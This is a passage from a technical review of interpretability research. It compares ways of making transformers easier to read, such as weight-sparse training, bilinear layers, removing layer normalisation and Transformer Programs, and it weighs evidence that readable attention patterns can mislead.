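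Drori blames the pruning rather than the sparse training. With thousands of nodes to choose from, the search can find combinations whose removal happens to produce the right answer. He also set removed nodes to zero instead of their average values, which gave smaller circuits but, he says, may have made them less faithful. A commenter on his post suggests a stricter method, in which a faithful circuit should keep working even when an opponent tries to make it fail by restoring some of the removed nodes.

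These results cast more doubt on the sixteenfold difference in average circuit size than on the circuits that Gao and colleagues checked by hand. The average depends on automatic pruning across all 20 tasks, while the bracket circuit correctly predicted new errors in the full model. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fail stricter tests, in which any node outside the circuit may take any value it has on ordinary text. Drori recommends repeating the size comparison with a pruning method that must find faithful circuits. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) also uses weight-sparse models to study how such choices affect claims about circuits.

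### Reading one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description can state when a single nonzero weight matters, without relying on circuits or tasks. They sampled weights from the feed-forward layers, set each one to zero in turn, and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They then used a language model to propose rules for these places, written as small programs. For example, in one of Drori's models, the predictions affected by one weight clustered around words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted".

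To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and restored it only where the rule applied:

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L₀)/(L_removed − L₀)

L₀ is the loss of the intact model, L_removed is the loss without the weight, and L_rule is the loss when the weight is restored only where the rule applies. If these are 2.000, 2.010 and 2.002, the rule recovers 80% of the weight's effect. A rule passes if it recovers at least 75% of the effect, if restoring the weight only where the rule doesn't apply recovers at most 25%, and if the rule applies to no more than half of all positions, which excludes rules that hold nearly everywhere.

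The table gives the share of nonzero weights whose rule reliably passed on ten new sets of text.

| Model | Weights with a verified description |
|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, trained on Python by Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse, trained on simple stories by Drori | 9.6% |
| Dense, with the same architecture and stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories are the fairest comparison, and the sparse one has about six times the share of describable weights. This supports the view that sparse training itself makes a model more readable, because the result doesn't depend on the pruning that Drori criticised. But at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models have no verified description. Roughly a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in these models passed. The rules also cover only when a weight matters,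 not what it contributes in those cases.

A dense model may still be readable in units larger than single weights, such as neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that an ordinary language model's computation can be described as sparsely with its neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. If so, some of the benefit of sparse training may already be available without it.

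### Sparse attention added after training

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, avoided most of the cost by starting with finished models and making only their attention sparse. They gave each pair of positions a gate that is either open or closed:

weightᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ·softmax(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d), where Aᵢⱼ = 1 with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ)

A closed gate gives a weight of exactly zero, which ordinary softmax never does. If q·k is 2, the gate is open with probability 0.88, and if it is −4, with probability 0.02. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of open links. Further training then minimises

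expected links + λ(loss − τ)

where τ is the highest acceptable loss. While the loss is below τ, λ falls and the pressure to close gates becomes relatively stronger. When the loss exceeds τ, λ rises until the model recovers. The method therefore keeps removing links until the predictions begin to suffer.

Draye and colleagues applied this to GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention links and OLMo kept 0.44%. In a 64-token text, this leaves each GPT-2 head with fewer than ten links on average. The target loss was 3.50 for GPT-2, up from 3.48 in the original model, and 2.29 for OLMo, up from 2.25. These increases correspond to about 2% and 4% higher perplexity.

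The researchers then looked for the smallest set of attention heads that accounts for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer. To copy a sequence of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse version needed 9, most of which showed a clear induction pattern. Across all tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. The reduction in heads is more informative, because a model with only a few thousandths of its links can hardly have a large circuit of links. The feed-forward networks remained as dense as before, and Draye and colleagues warn against treating such circuits as complete explanations.

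The clearest example is a four-layer model trained on two-digit addition. In the ordinary version, information about each digit spreads to every position. In the sparse version, the first layer attends to the two digits being added, and the next attends to the carry only when there is one. Both versions get the sums right, so sparse attention made this model easier to read but didn't repair a failure.

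Draye and colleagues also traced how features in GPT-2 influence one another. They used cross-layer transcoders, networks that replace the feed-forward layers with combinations of a few features. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence from "large" to the answer "small", a share that took more than forty heads in the original. The five heads appeared to work in parallel, each reading directly from the word "large". This parallel arrangement needs checking by other means, because *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) found in a small model with a known mechanism that transcoders can make a chain of steps look like several direct connections.

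## Models rebuilt from parts that can be analysed exactly or separately

Weight-sparse training removes most of a transformer's connections but leaves its operations unchanged. Researchers have also changed the operations, either to remove a step that blocks exact analysis or to keep different kinds of information separate. Some of these changes alter one step of an otherwise ordinary language model. The most drastic constrains the whole network so that it can be converted into a computer program.

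### Bilinear layers

The activation function in an ordinary feed-forward layer makes the effect of one input depend on how far the others have already pushed the neuron, so the layer is hard to understand from its weights. Many current language models use a gated version, (Wx)⊙σ(Vx), which multiplies two sets of weighted sums after applying a nonlinear function σ to one of them. A bilinear layer leaves out σ:

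g(x) = (Wx)⊙(Vx)

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, developed a suggestion by Lee Sharkey into a way of reading such layers. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs, so its output contains only products of pairs of inputs. Any weighted sum of these neurons is therefore a quadratic form xᵀQx, and the matrix Q follows directly from the weights. The order of the two inputs in a product doesn't matter, so we can take Q to be symmetric. It then has perpendicular eigenvectors vᵢ with real eigenvalues λᵢ, and

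xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)²

Each term depends on one direction in the input, and the terms don't interact.

For a two-dimensional example, let x₁ be 1 if the current word is a negation such as "not", and let x₂ be 1 if the story is heading for a negative word such as "bad". A neuron with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) outputs x₁x₂, which is 1 only when both are present. Its matrix Q has 0 on the diagonal and 1/2 elsewhere. The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1/2, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −1/2, which gives

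x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4

If only one input is present, the two terms are 1/4 and −1/4 and cancel. If both are present, they are 1 and 0.

Pearce and colleagues found a similar pattern in a six-layer, 33-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories. One feature of a sparse autoencoder made positive words more likely when a negation appeared where the model would otherwise have predicted a negative word. The matrix for this feature had two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. When the feature was active, the two corresponding eigenvectors alone predicted its strength with a correlation of 0.76. The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit.

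Their image classifiers, which had a single bilinear layer, allowed stricter tests. They trained one to recognise images that resembled either a particular handwritten 1 or its negative, a rule taken from a public interpretability challenge. The weights had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector computed the required similarity. One eigenvector can detect both the 1 and its negative because the layer squares the similarity, which removes the sign.

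In digit classifiers trained without added noise, some eigenvectors had large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting. Pearce and colleagues used these pixels to build masks that made the classifier misread digits, and the masks worked better than randomly shuffled ones. Adding noise to the training images made the eigenvectors look more like digits. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, also reports more interpretable features with noisy training. Adding noise therefore reduced overfitting and made the model easier to read, though the researchers judged readability by eye.

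In deeper models, the method requires a choice of output directions to analyse. Pearce and colleagues took these directions from sparse autoencoders, which are trained on data and only approximate the model's activations. For a model with 335 million parameters, they trained one autoencoder 16 times as long as another. The average correlation between features and their two-eigenvector approximations was 0.59 with the longer training and 0.17 with the shorter, while the reconstruction error was nearly the same. The decomposition of the layer is exact, but how simple it looks depends heavily on the autoencoder.

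Small models with bilinear layers perform almost as well as those with SwiGLU, the common gated layer. On TinyStories, their loss was 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU, which is about 1.6% higher perplexity. The gap almost vanished when the models had equal training time instead of equal data. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, an already trained model with 1.1 billion parameters, to use bilinear layers. Its gate computes x·sigmoid(βx), which becomes the straight line x/2 when β reaches 0, so they lowered β gradually during further training. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than in a model that had the same further training without the conversion.

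### Removing layer normalisation

Replacing the feed-forward layers leaves another nonlinear step in place, because transformers normalise the running total before each layer reads it:

LN(x) = γ⊙(x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ is the mean of the vector's entries, σ is their standard deviation, and γ and β are learned. Neighbouring layers can absorb everything except the division by σ. This division makes the effect of each component depend on all the others.

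Suppose the final normalisation divides the running total by its length. One component writes 3 in the direction of the right answer, and another writes 4 in a perpendicular direction. The total has length 5, so the answer's score is 3/5 = 0.6. Without the second component, the length would be 3 and the score 3/3 = 1. The second component lowers the score by 0.4, although it writes nothing in the answer's direction. Direct logit attribution, the method described at the start for splitting an output among components, keeps the length at 5 and so gives the second component a contribution of 0.

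Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced σ with a constant, its average over a sample of text. Doing this everywhere at once broke the model irreparably, so he changed one normalisation layer at a time and trained the model briefly after each change, which let the loss recover. The first token and the markers between texts needed their own constant until near the end, because their σ is much larger. This took about two hours on one graphics processor.

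*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. It added a penalty that keeps σ similar across positions. The table compares each model with a control that had the same amount of further training but kept its normalisation.

| Model | Loss with normalisation | Loss without | Increase in perplexity |
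|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, Heimersheim | 2.966 | 3.000 | 3.5% |
| GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues | 3.013 | 3.080 | 6.9% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.6% |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.6% |

The controls matter because further training on this text improved the models by itself. The original GPT-2 Small had a loss of 3.10, so without a control, removing normalisation would seem to have helped. Heimersheim estimates that a loss gap of 0.05 is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

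Baroni and colleagues then tested whether removing normalisation made two standard methods of analysis more accurate. In the original GPT-2 Small, direct logit attribution differed from the true direct effect of an attention head by 49% of the average effect. In the model without normalisation, the error was zero, as it must be mathematically. This result covers only a head's direct effect on the output, not its effects through later layers.

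The other method, attribution patching, estimates the result of an interchange intervention by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient, which avoids running the network again for every component. Researchers had suspected that normalisation caused its errors. But on 480 prompts about indirect objects, the errors stayed about the same without normalisation, so other nonlinear steps are probably responsible.

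The models also lost some of their ability to express uncertainty. GPT-2 Medium became overconfident, and its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) "Confidence neurons" in the last feed-forward layer, which affect all possible answers about equally, partly explain this. Much like the second component in the example, they lower every score by making the running total longer. Replacing their activity with its average raised the original model's loss, but had no effect on the model without normalisation. Dividing by σ had therefore made the model harder to analyse, but had also helped it express uncertainty.

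The modified GPT-2 XL had a more serious problem. Its average loss on the Pile, a varied text collection, was 130, compared with 2.44 for the original model. The median loss barely changed, from 1.01 to 1.09, so a very small number of texts caused the high average. The problem disappeared when the researchers excluded texts containing tokens, such as control characters, that never occurred in the further training.

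### Separate streams for tokens and context

By the middle layers of an ordinary transformer, the running total at a word may also contain information about many other words, as it did in the recall models. In March 2026, Clayton Kerce and Alexis Fox published two designs that split the running total into a token stream and a context stream.

*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) describes a model with two streams. Only attention writes to the token stream, which starts with the word embeddings, and only the feed-forward layers write to the context stream, which starts at zero. The design can also limit how heads exchange information. In the recommended version, a single number controls the flow between each pair of heads, so six heads need a table of 36 numbers.

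The paper reports that this version's loss is 2.5% higher than the comparison model's (2.48 compared with 2.42). But the comparison model also had divided streams, and in a separate experiment dividing them raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67. The increase relative to an ordinary transformer is therefore probably more than twice as large.

Kerce and Fox report that removing the token stream raised the loss by 36%, while removing the context stream raised it by 9.5%. They offer this as evidence that the streams do different work, but the evidence is weak because the token stream contains the input words, and any language model would do badly without those.

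*Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) takes the separation further with its Late Fusion Architecture. The token stream never changes, and all layers write to the context stream. Attention heads can copy only from the token stream. If a head gives "key" a weight of 0.7 and "box" a weight of 0.3, it adds 0.7 of the original vector for "key" and 0.3 of the one for "box", within the head's own part of the vector. This makes it easy to see what a head copies, though its weights still depend on both streams.

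The four models in this paper had 13 to 22 million parameters and six layers of six heads, and were trained on TinyStories. Kerce and Fox tested them on coreference, the task of linking a pronoun to the noun it stands for, by checking which word each head attended to most. The best Late Fusion head attended most to the correct noun in 48.3% of cases, and the best standard head in 46.9%. With 29 test cases, that difference is smaller than one case. The Dual-Stream paper reports 25–30% for standard heads, which is hard to reconcile with 46.9%.

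The models differed more clearly in where their best heads were. All five leading Late Fusion heads were in two neighbouring layers, while the best standard heads were more spread out. Late Fusion heads were also more consistent when the nouns swapped places, as in "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it" and "Tim saw a box and a key. He used it". On average, 42% of the heads counted preferred the same noun in both versions, compared with 19% in the standard model, but this result comes from only three pairs of sentences.

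In the main intervention, Kerce and Fox switched off the heads whose attention depended most on word order. They then measured how much more the pronoun still attended to the sensible noun (the key) than to the other one. They report the change as Cohen's d, the change in the mean divided by the typical spread between prompts.

| Model | Heads switched off | Cohen's d | Preference before and after |
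|---|---|---|---|
| Late Fusion | 7 | −0.158 | 0.0058 → 0.0008 |
| Standard transformer | 3 | −0.298 | Not reported |
| Over-constrained variant | 5 | −0.672 | 0.0201 → 0.0068 |

The fair comparison for the abstract's −0.158 is the standard transformer's −0.298. The abstract instead compares it with −0.672, which makes the difference much larger. It attributes the −0.672 to "baselines", but that figure belongs to the designers' own variant, in which the feed-forward layers also keep the heads apart.

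Even a d of −0.158 doesn't establish that the Late Fusion model stayed sensitive to meaning. The model initially had only a slight preference for the sensible noun, and it lost 86% of that preference, compared with 66% for the over-constrained variant. Its d is small because the initial preference was small relative to the spread. The measure also covers only attention, so it doesn't show whether the model's predictions changed.

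Late Fusion had a loss of 1.906, compared with 1.811 for the standard transformer. The paper reports this as an increase in loss of about 5%, which corresponds to 10% higher perplexity. The standard model had 20% more parameters, which may explain some of the gap.

### Transformers that convert into code

Friedman, Wettig and Chen restricted the transformer much further in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023). Their method converts a trained transformer into a program, whereas earlier tools converted programs written by people into transformer weights (*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, 2024).

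The running total of a Transformer Program has a separate slot for each named variable. An attention head uses a learned rule to match positions, then either copies the value from one matching position or adds the values from all of them. A feed-forward layer is a lookup table. At the start of training, a head can mix several variables, for example 70% of one and 30% of another. As the temperature falls, the mixture gradually narrows to one variable. A converter then writes the result as Python code.

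In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) retested the method on nine tasks with short inputs, such as seven symbols or two-digit numbers. They trained 2,160 models in 48 sizes. The table gives the accuracy of the best models, then the best results after the researchers changed the training.

| Task | Single tokens right | Whole answers right | Whole answers after changes |
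|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often each symbol occurs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sort symbols | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse the input | 99.96% | 99.79% | 99.79% |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.89% | 98.60% | 98.60% |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.35% | 95.75% | 96.50% |
| Count the symbols that are equally frequent | 98.41% | 97.45% | 100% |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% | 57.60% |
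| Add two numbers | 75.12% | 2.73% | 76.30% |
| Add with letters marking digit positions | 91.52% | 39.66% | 84.22% |

The improvements on ranking and addition came from several simultaneous changes to the data and the models, and the new ranking test also had more ties.

The counting program had a perfect score, but an automatic checker found that it answered six when the input was seven 4s. The code showed that the program had counted seven correctly but could only output labels from one to six, because no training example had needed a seven. Lee and colleagues added examples with higher counts and retrained five models, each of which was right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols. The missing label was only part of the problem, since another model had failed on some counts of six, for which a label existed. The repair is still unusually complete, because the researchers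 used the code to explain a failure and choose a fix, then confirmed the result with an exhaustive test.

The ranking program was much harder to understand. It had over 2,000 lines of code and 96 learned components. For the input 1 3 4 3 4 4 4, it output 4 4 1 instead of 4 3 1. Lee and colleagues traced the wrong second symbol to a component that had correctly counted four 4s. Without this count, the correct symbol, 3, scored slightly higher than 4 (15.89 against 15.80). The count lowered the score for 3 by 8.58 but the score for 4 by only 1.45, so the program repeated the 4. The researchers explained this error but did not recover the program's full algorithm. Friedman and colleagues had already acknowledged that their programs could be complicated and unintuitive, and that the method struggled with longer inputs.

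Turning mixtures into single choices can also destroy a good solution. During training, one addition model got 90.5% of whole answers right while it could still mix variables, but the program extracted from it at that moment got 14.2% right. On the task of counting equally frequent symbols, all five models passed 99.8% during training with the improved data, but only one finished with a perfect program. The extracted code therefore describes the final program exactly, but may compute something quite different from the network that learned the task.

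### How the four approaches compare

| Change | Who defined the measure of readability | Baseline | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear layers | Mostly Pearce and colleagues; the known image rule came from a public challenge | The same model with SwiGLU | 1.6% higher perplexity on TinyStories |
| No layer normalisation | Other researchers, before the change | The same model with equal further training | 1.5–7% higher perplexity and worse calibration |
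| Separate streams | The designers | A standard transformer and the designers' own variants | 10% higher perplexity for Late Fusion |
| Transformer Programs | The task itself, in tests by a later group | Correct answers and the network before conversion | Accuracy, often severely, on harder tasks |

The best-controlled evidence for a gain in transparency comes from removing layer normalisation. The researchers used existing measures, included a control that isolates the change, and reported that one of the two methods did not improve. The Late Fusion results are the least secure because they rely on new measures, few test cases and a misleading baseline.

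The gains from bilinear layers and from removing normalisation could in principle be combined, but the resulting network may still be too complex to understand, even if each part can be analysed exactly. Each bilinear layer can double the degree of the polynomial that the network computes. Even without normalisation and with attention weights held fixed, six such layers could produce a polynomial of degree 64, which would have far too many terms for anyone to read.

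## Proofs and tests showing that readable parts can mislead

Part of a network can look simple and still reveal little about how the model reaches its answers. Researchers have studied this mostly with attention patterns, which are easy to plot and often resemble what a person would do.

### Many ways to match brackets

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used Dyck languages, which are sets of strings with balanced brackets. The string ( [ ] ) is valid, while ( [ ) ] is not. A programmer would check a string with a stack, which holds the open brackets in order, so the one on top is always the next to close. A transformer can imitate a stack by attending to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Earlier researchers had observed trained models with attention heads that do this, and others had designed such a head by hand.

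Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer doesn't have to work this way. They analysed two-layer models whose first layer passes on only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. Their proof relies on the fact that a matched pair has no effect on which bracket must close next. After ( [ ], for example, the round bracket must close next, however many pairs of square brackets are added. If each extra pair adds a vector c to the output of the second attention layer, and c isn't zero, the total eventually outweighs everything else. Layer normalisation then leaves only the direction of c, which doesn't depend on the bracket that is still open. For the model to be right at every length, c must be zero, so the contributions of [ and ] have to cancel.

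They can cancel if the attention scores satisfy

score of [ − score of ] = the same constant for every closing bracket that makes the query

If the constant is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, `[` always gets twice the weight of `]`. The model can compensate by giving `]` a value vector twice as long as that of `[` and opposite in direction. Wen and colleagues call this condition "balance". It restricts only the relative scores of the two partners, so many different attention patterns can satisfy it.

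One of these patterns gives every position the same weight. Suppose ( has the value vector (1, 0), while [ and ] have (0, 1) and (0, −1). For the input ( [ ] [ ] the vectors add up to (1, 0), meaning only the round bracket is still open. A start token that adds nothing to the sum brings the number of positions to six, so the average is (1/6, 0). Layer normalisation then restores the vector's length, which avoids the dilution that caused errors in the weight-sparse model's bracket counter.

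In the uniform model, the attention map is the same for every input of a given length. The value vectors and the feed-forward network do all the computation that distinguishes these inputs, and a plot of the attention doesn't show it. Wen and colleagues trained models with attention fixed this way, and they reached over 99% accuracy.

They also prove that removing weights from a large random transformer can produce a close approximation of any smaller transformer. The large model has four times as many layers, so some layers only have to pass their input on. Any single matrix can therefore look the same in two pruned models that compute different things. This rules out a general method for reading the algorithm from one matrix, but it doesn't show that training produces such pairs of models.

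The balance proof also assumes a perfect model. Wen and colleagues proved a version that allows small errors, but for the language in their experiments it requires a loss below about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰, even at the shortest length it covers. Their argument about trained models therefore depends on the experiments.

### What training found

The main experiments used two types of bracket, up to four levels of nesting and strings of fewer than 28 symbols. All the models had two layers with one attention head each, and predicted the last closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy. Most of their attention patterns didn't resemble a stack, and the patterns varied with the random seed, the learning rate and the positional encoding.

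Wen and colleagues measured the variation by adding up the squared differences between the attention weights of two models. Across 40 seeds, the average was 2.20 with position codes and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. The average fell to 0.24 when they fixed the first layer's output, so restricting the architecture made training much more consistent.

The comparison with random patterns is of limited use because the measure depends on how concentrated the attention is. Two heads that put all their weight on different positions differ by 2, while the weights (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4) differ by only 0.02. In a further test, the second layers differed by 7.7 on average, more than twice the random value of 3.33, probably because their attention was more concentrated than the random patterns. The experiments still show that models with nearly the same accuracy can have very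 different attention.

An attention pattern can also be readable but irrelevant to the task. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to copy strings of brackets, which it did with over 96% accuracy. Some of its attention patterns focused on closing brackets or on one type of bracket, but these patterns don't help with copying. The model can copy a token without attention because its running total (the residual stream) already contains that token.

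### A repair that leaves the attention unreadable

The balance condition also suggested a way to improve accuracy on longer strings. A balanced group of brackets at the start of a string shouldn't affect later predictions. Wen and colleagues therefore trained models with a penalty on the squared difference between their outputs for a string s and for the same string after such a group:

penalty = average of (output for s after the group − output for s)²

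They tested the models on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times the training length. The penalty brought the models closer to balance and improved their accuracy.

It is less certain whether better balance caused the improvement. Among models trained on complete strings without the penalty, those closer to balance did better on long inputs. This relationship disappeared in a second experiment, where strings could stop before all the brackets had closed, but the penalty still helped. The penalty also exposed the models to inputs up to eight symbols longer than the original strings, which may have contributed to the improvement. Whatever the cause, the repair doesn't require readable attention, because the uniform pattern satisfies the balance condition perfectly.

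### Simplified models on new inputs

Some transformers do learn the stack-like pattern. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) describes two-layer models trained on 200,000 strings, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten levels deep. The second layer attended mostly to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. This project is separate from the Transformer Programs of Friedman, Wettig and Chen.

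The size of the task may explain the difference. The cancelling solution in the proof by Wen and colleagues uses a separate direction for each combination of type and depth. Their task needs 8 directions, and their models had a width of 50. The larger task would need 200 directions, but the models used for it had a width of only 32. This may have favoured a solution based on attention. Neither paper tested this explanation.

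Friedman and colleagues then tested whether a simplified version of a readable head still predicts what the model does. They collected the second layer's keys and queries on 1,000 training strings, kept only the directions that accounted for most of the variation, and reran the model. They then compared its predictions with the original ones on closing brackets at least ten positions after their matching opening brackets.

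| Test strings | Original model | Simplified version |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar arrangements of opening and closing brackets, with different types | Perfect | With 4 of 32 directions, nearly 100% the same predictions |
| New arrangements | Almost perfect | With 4 directions, considerably different predictions |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% right | With 8 directions, poor results at depths 11 and 12, where the original did better |

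The simplified version kept directions that captured whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but captured the depth itself less precisely. On new arrangements of brackets, it often attended to a position an even number of places from the right one. It had apparently lost weaker directions that matter little for familiar strings but determine the answer on new ones.

Friedman and colleagues also tried a simplification that had the opposite effect, putting all of the second layer's attention on the highest-scoring position. The simplified model reproduced the original's predictions on familiar and new arrangements, but it was slightly more accurate than the original on deeper strings, so anyone who relied on it would have overestimated the original's accuracy there.

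They found a similar gap in four-layer models trained on Java code. When they reduced the keys and queries of one induction-like head from 64 directions to 16, the model kept 75% of its correct predictions for repeated words in Java, but only 61% in one of the languages it hadn't seen. They found no gap on Java code with deeper nesting, possibly because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

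Friedman and colleagues point out that choosing the directions from a wider range of inputs might reduce the gap. That wouldn't help if new inputs depend on a feature that remains weak in the data. Drori's pruned circuits later failed in a similar way on new combinations of names.

### Does sparse attention explain predictions better?

Researchers have also used attention to explain individual decisions. These explanations can mislead because the models usually apply attention to hidden states rather than to the words themselves, and the hidden state at one word also contains information about others. A classifier of film reviews that gives weight to only three words may therefore base its answer on other words too.

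Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, compared softmax with sparsemax, which can set weights to exactly zero. For the scores 1, 0.5 and −1, softmax gives about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, while sparsemax gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The researchers trained two-layer transformers and LSTMs that read text in both directions on film reviews (IMDb), shorter opinion texts (SST) and newsgroup posts about sport (20News).

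They measured the importance of each word and each hidden state by the gradient, which shows how strongly a small change in its vector would affect the prediction. They then compared both rankings with the attention weights. The table reports Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Each cell gives the result with softmax, then with sparsemax.

| Model and data | Agreement with important words | Agreement with important hidden states |
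|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDb | 0.36 → 0.31 | 0.77 → 0.98 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 → 0.44 | 0.76 → 0.92 |
| LSTM, SST | 0.25 → 0.45 | 0.80 → 0.97 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.89 → 0.88 |
| LSTM, 20News | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.78 → 0.98 |
| Transformer, 20News | 0.54 → 0.47 | 0.62 → 0.76 |

Sparse attention usually identified the important hidden states better. This is partly automatic, because a state with zero weight adds nothing to the average. The agreement between attention weights and the importance of words fell in four of the six cases. Meister and colleagues concluded that there was no good reason to believe sparse attention makes models more interpretable.

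Part of the fall may come from the measure, which compares the order of every pair of words. If attention gives weight to only 5 of 100 words, 4,465 of the 4,950 pairs are tied at zero. Even if those five words are the most important and in the right order, and the importance scores have no ties, this version of Kendall's correlation can't exceed √(485/4,950), or about 0.31. When Meister and colleagues measured importance by deleting each word instead, agreement rose in three cases and fell in three.

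A different measurement supports their main argument better. They calculated how evenly the words influenced a hidden state, on a scale from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence). The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93 and changed little with sparsemax. A sparse set of hidden states therefore doesn't identify a sparse set of words.

This objection has less force when attention reads the tokens directly, as in the first layer of the sparse addition model by Draye and colleagues. Barez and colleagues list interpretable attention patterns as the benefit of such training. But in later layers, a readable pattern shows only which positions the model uses, not what those positions contain. Meister and colleagues also mention a study by Treviso and Martins in which sparse attention did make their measure of explanation more useful.

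### Making hidden states more varied

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, had already tried to repair the hidden states. They found that an LSTM's hidden states at different words tend to point in similar directions, so changing the attention weights barely changes the weighted average of the states. For example, if the states are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give (1, 0.08), and swapping the weights gives (1, −0.08). If the states are perpendicular, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same swap changes the average from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9).

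They measured similarity by the average cosine between each state and the mean state, which is 1 when all the states point in the same direction. One repair, the Diversity LSTM, adds this similarity to the training loss as a penalty. Another, the Orthogonal LSTM, removes from each new state h the part that lies along m, the combined direction of the earlier states:

h′ = h − (h·m / m·m)m

If h is (3, 4) and m is (1, 0), the new state is (0, 4).

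On IMDb, the penalty lowered the similarity from 0.69 to 0.08 and accuracy from 89.5% to 88.5%. Across all tasks, the average correlation between attention and the gradient measure rose from 0.54 to 0.76. The correlation fell only on SNLI, from 0.58 to 0.51, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. These are Pearson correlations, which give more influence to the few words with large weights, so they aren't comparable with those of Meister and colleagues.

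Mohankumar and colleagues also removed hidden states in order of their attention weights. On several datasets, the prediction changed after fewer removals in the repaired models, so high attention was a better sign of influence. Shuffling the weights also had a larger effect, but that follows almost directly from making the hidden states different from one another.

Fifteen computer science graduates then compared attention maps from the ordinary LSTM and the Diversity LSTM. They preferred the repaired model's map in 72% of restaurant and business reviews and in 62% of the SNLI examples. Its maps looked more convincing to the graduates, but they didn't have to predict what the model would do.

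*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) reviews this and similar attempts, and its subtitle is a practical objection: why use attention when saliency methods exist? Saliency methods, such as gradients, estimate the influence of the input words directly. If researchers judge attention by how well it agrees with gradients, they could use the gradients themselves. The repair is more useful if the goal is a model whose own computation is easier to inspect.

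### Checks for a claim of greater transparency

These results suggest that anyone claiming a model is more transparent needs to compare it with an equally capable baseline, use several seeds, run causal tests, include unfamiliar inputs and make predictions before looking at the results.

Comparing a model with an equally capable baseline, like the dense model that Gao and colleagues used, prevents researchers from mistaking a weaker model for a clearer one. For the Diversity LSTM, one relevant comparison is a network that reads each word separately before applying attention. On SST, this simple network scored 80.05% and the Diversity LSTM 79.95%, so the repaired LSTM gained nothing measurable from reading words in context. On a question-answering task, the simple network scored 42% and the Diversity LSTM 100%, so the LSTM's greater transparency is more valuable there.

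Researchers should look for the same mechanism in several seeds because one readable model may be an exception. If a pattern appears in only half of training runs, a study of one model has a 50% chance of finding it, while a study of five models has about a 3% chance of finding it in all five. When the mechanism differs between seeds, the explanation applies to a particular model rather than to the architecture.

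A causal test has to change part of the model under study and keep the rest fixed, because retraining everything can hide the model's dependence on that part. Meister and colleagues trained a new film-review LSTM with very different attention from the original, and it was just as accurate, at 90%. When they forced different attention on the original model without retraining its other weights, accuracy fell to 76%. Other attention patterns can therefore work equally well if the other weights are trained with them, but the original model depended on its own pattern.

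Researchers also disagree about what interventions show. Makelov and colleagues argued that replacing only part of an activation may create the illusion of a mechanism. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that their definition of an illusion would also exclude intuitive and desirable explanations. It attributes the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method. A claim is therefore safer if it holds under more than one kind of intervention.

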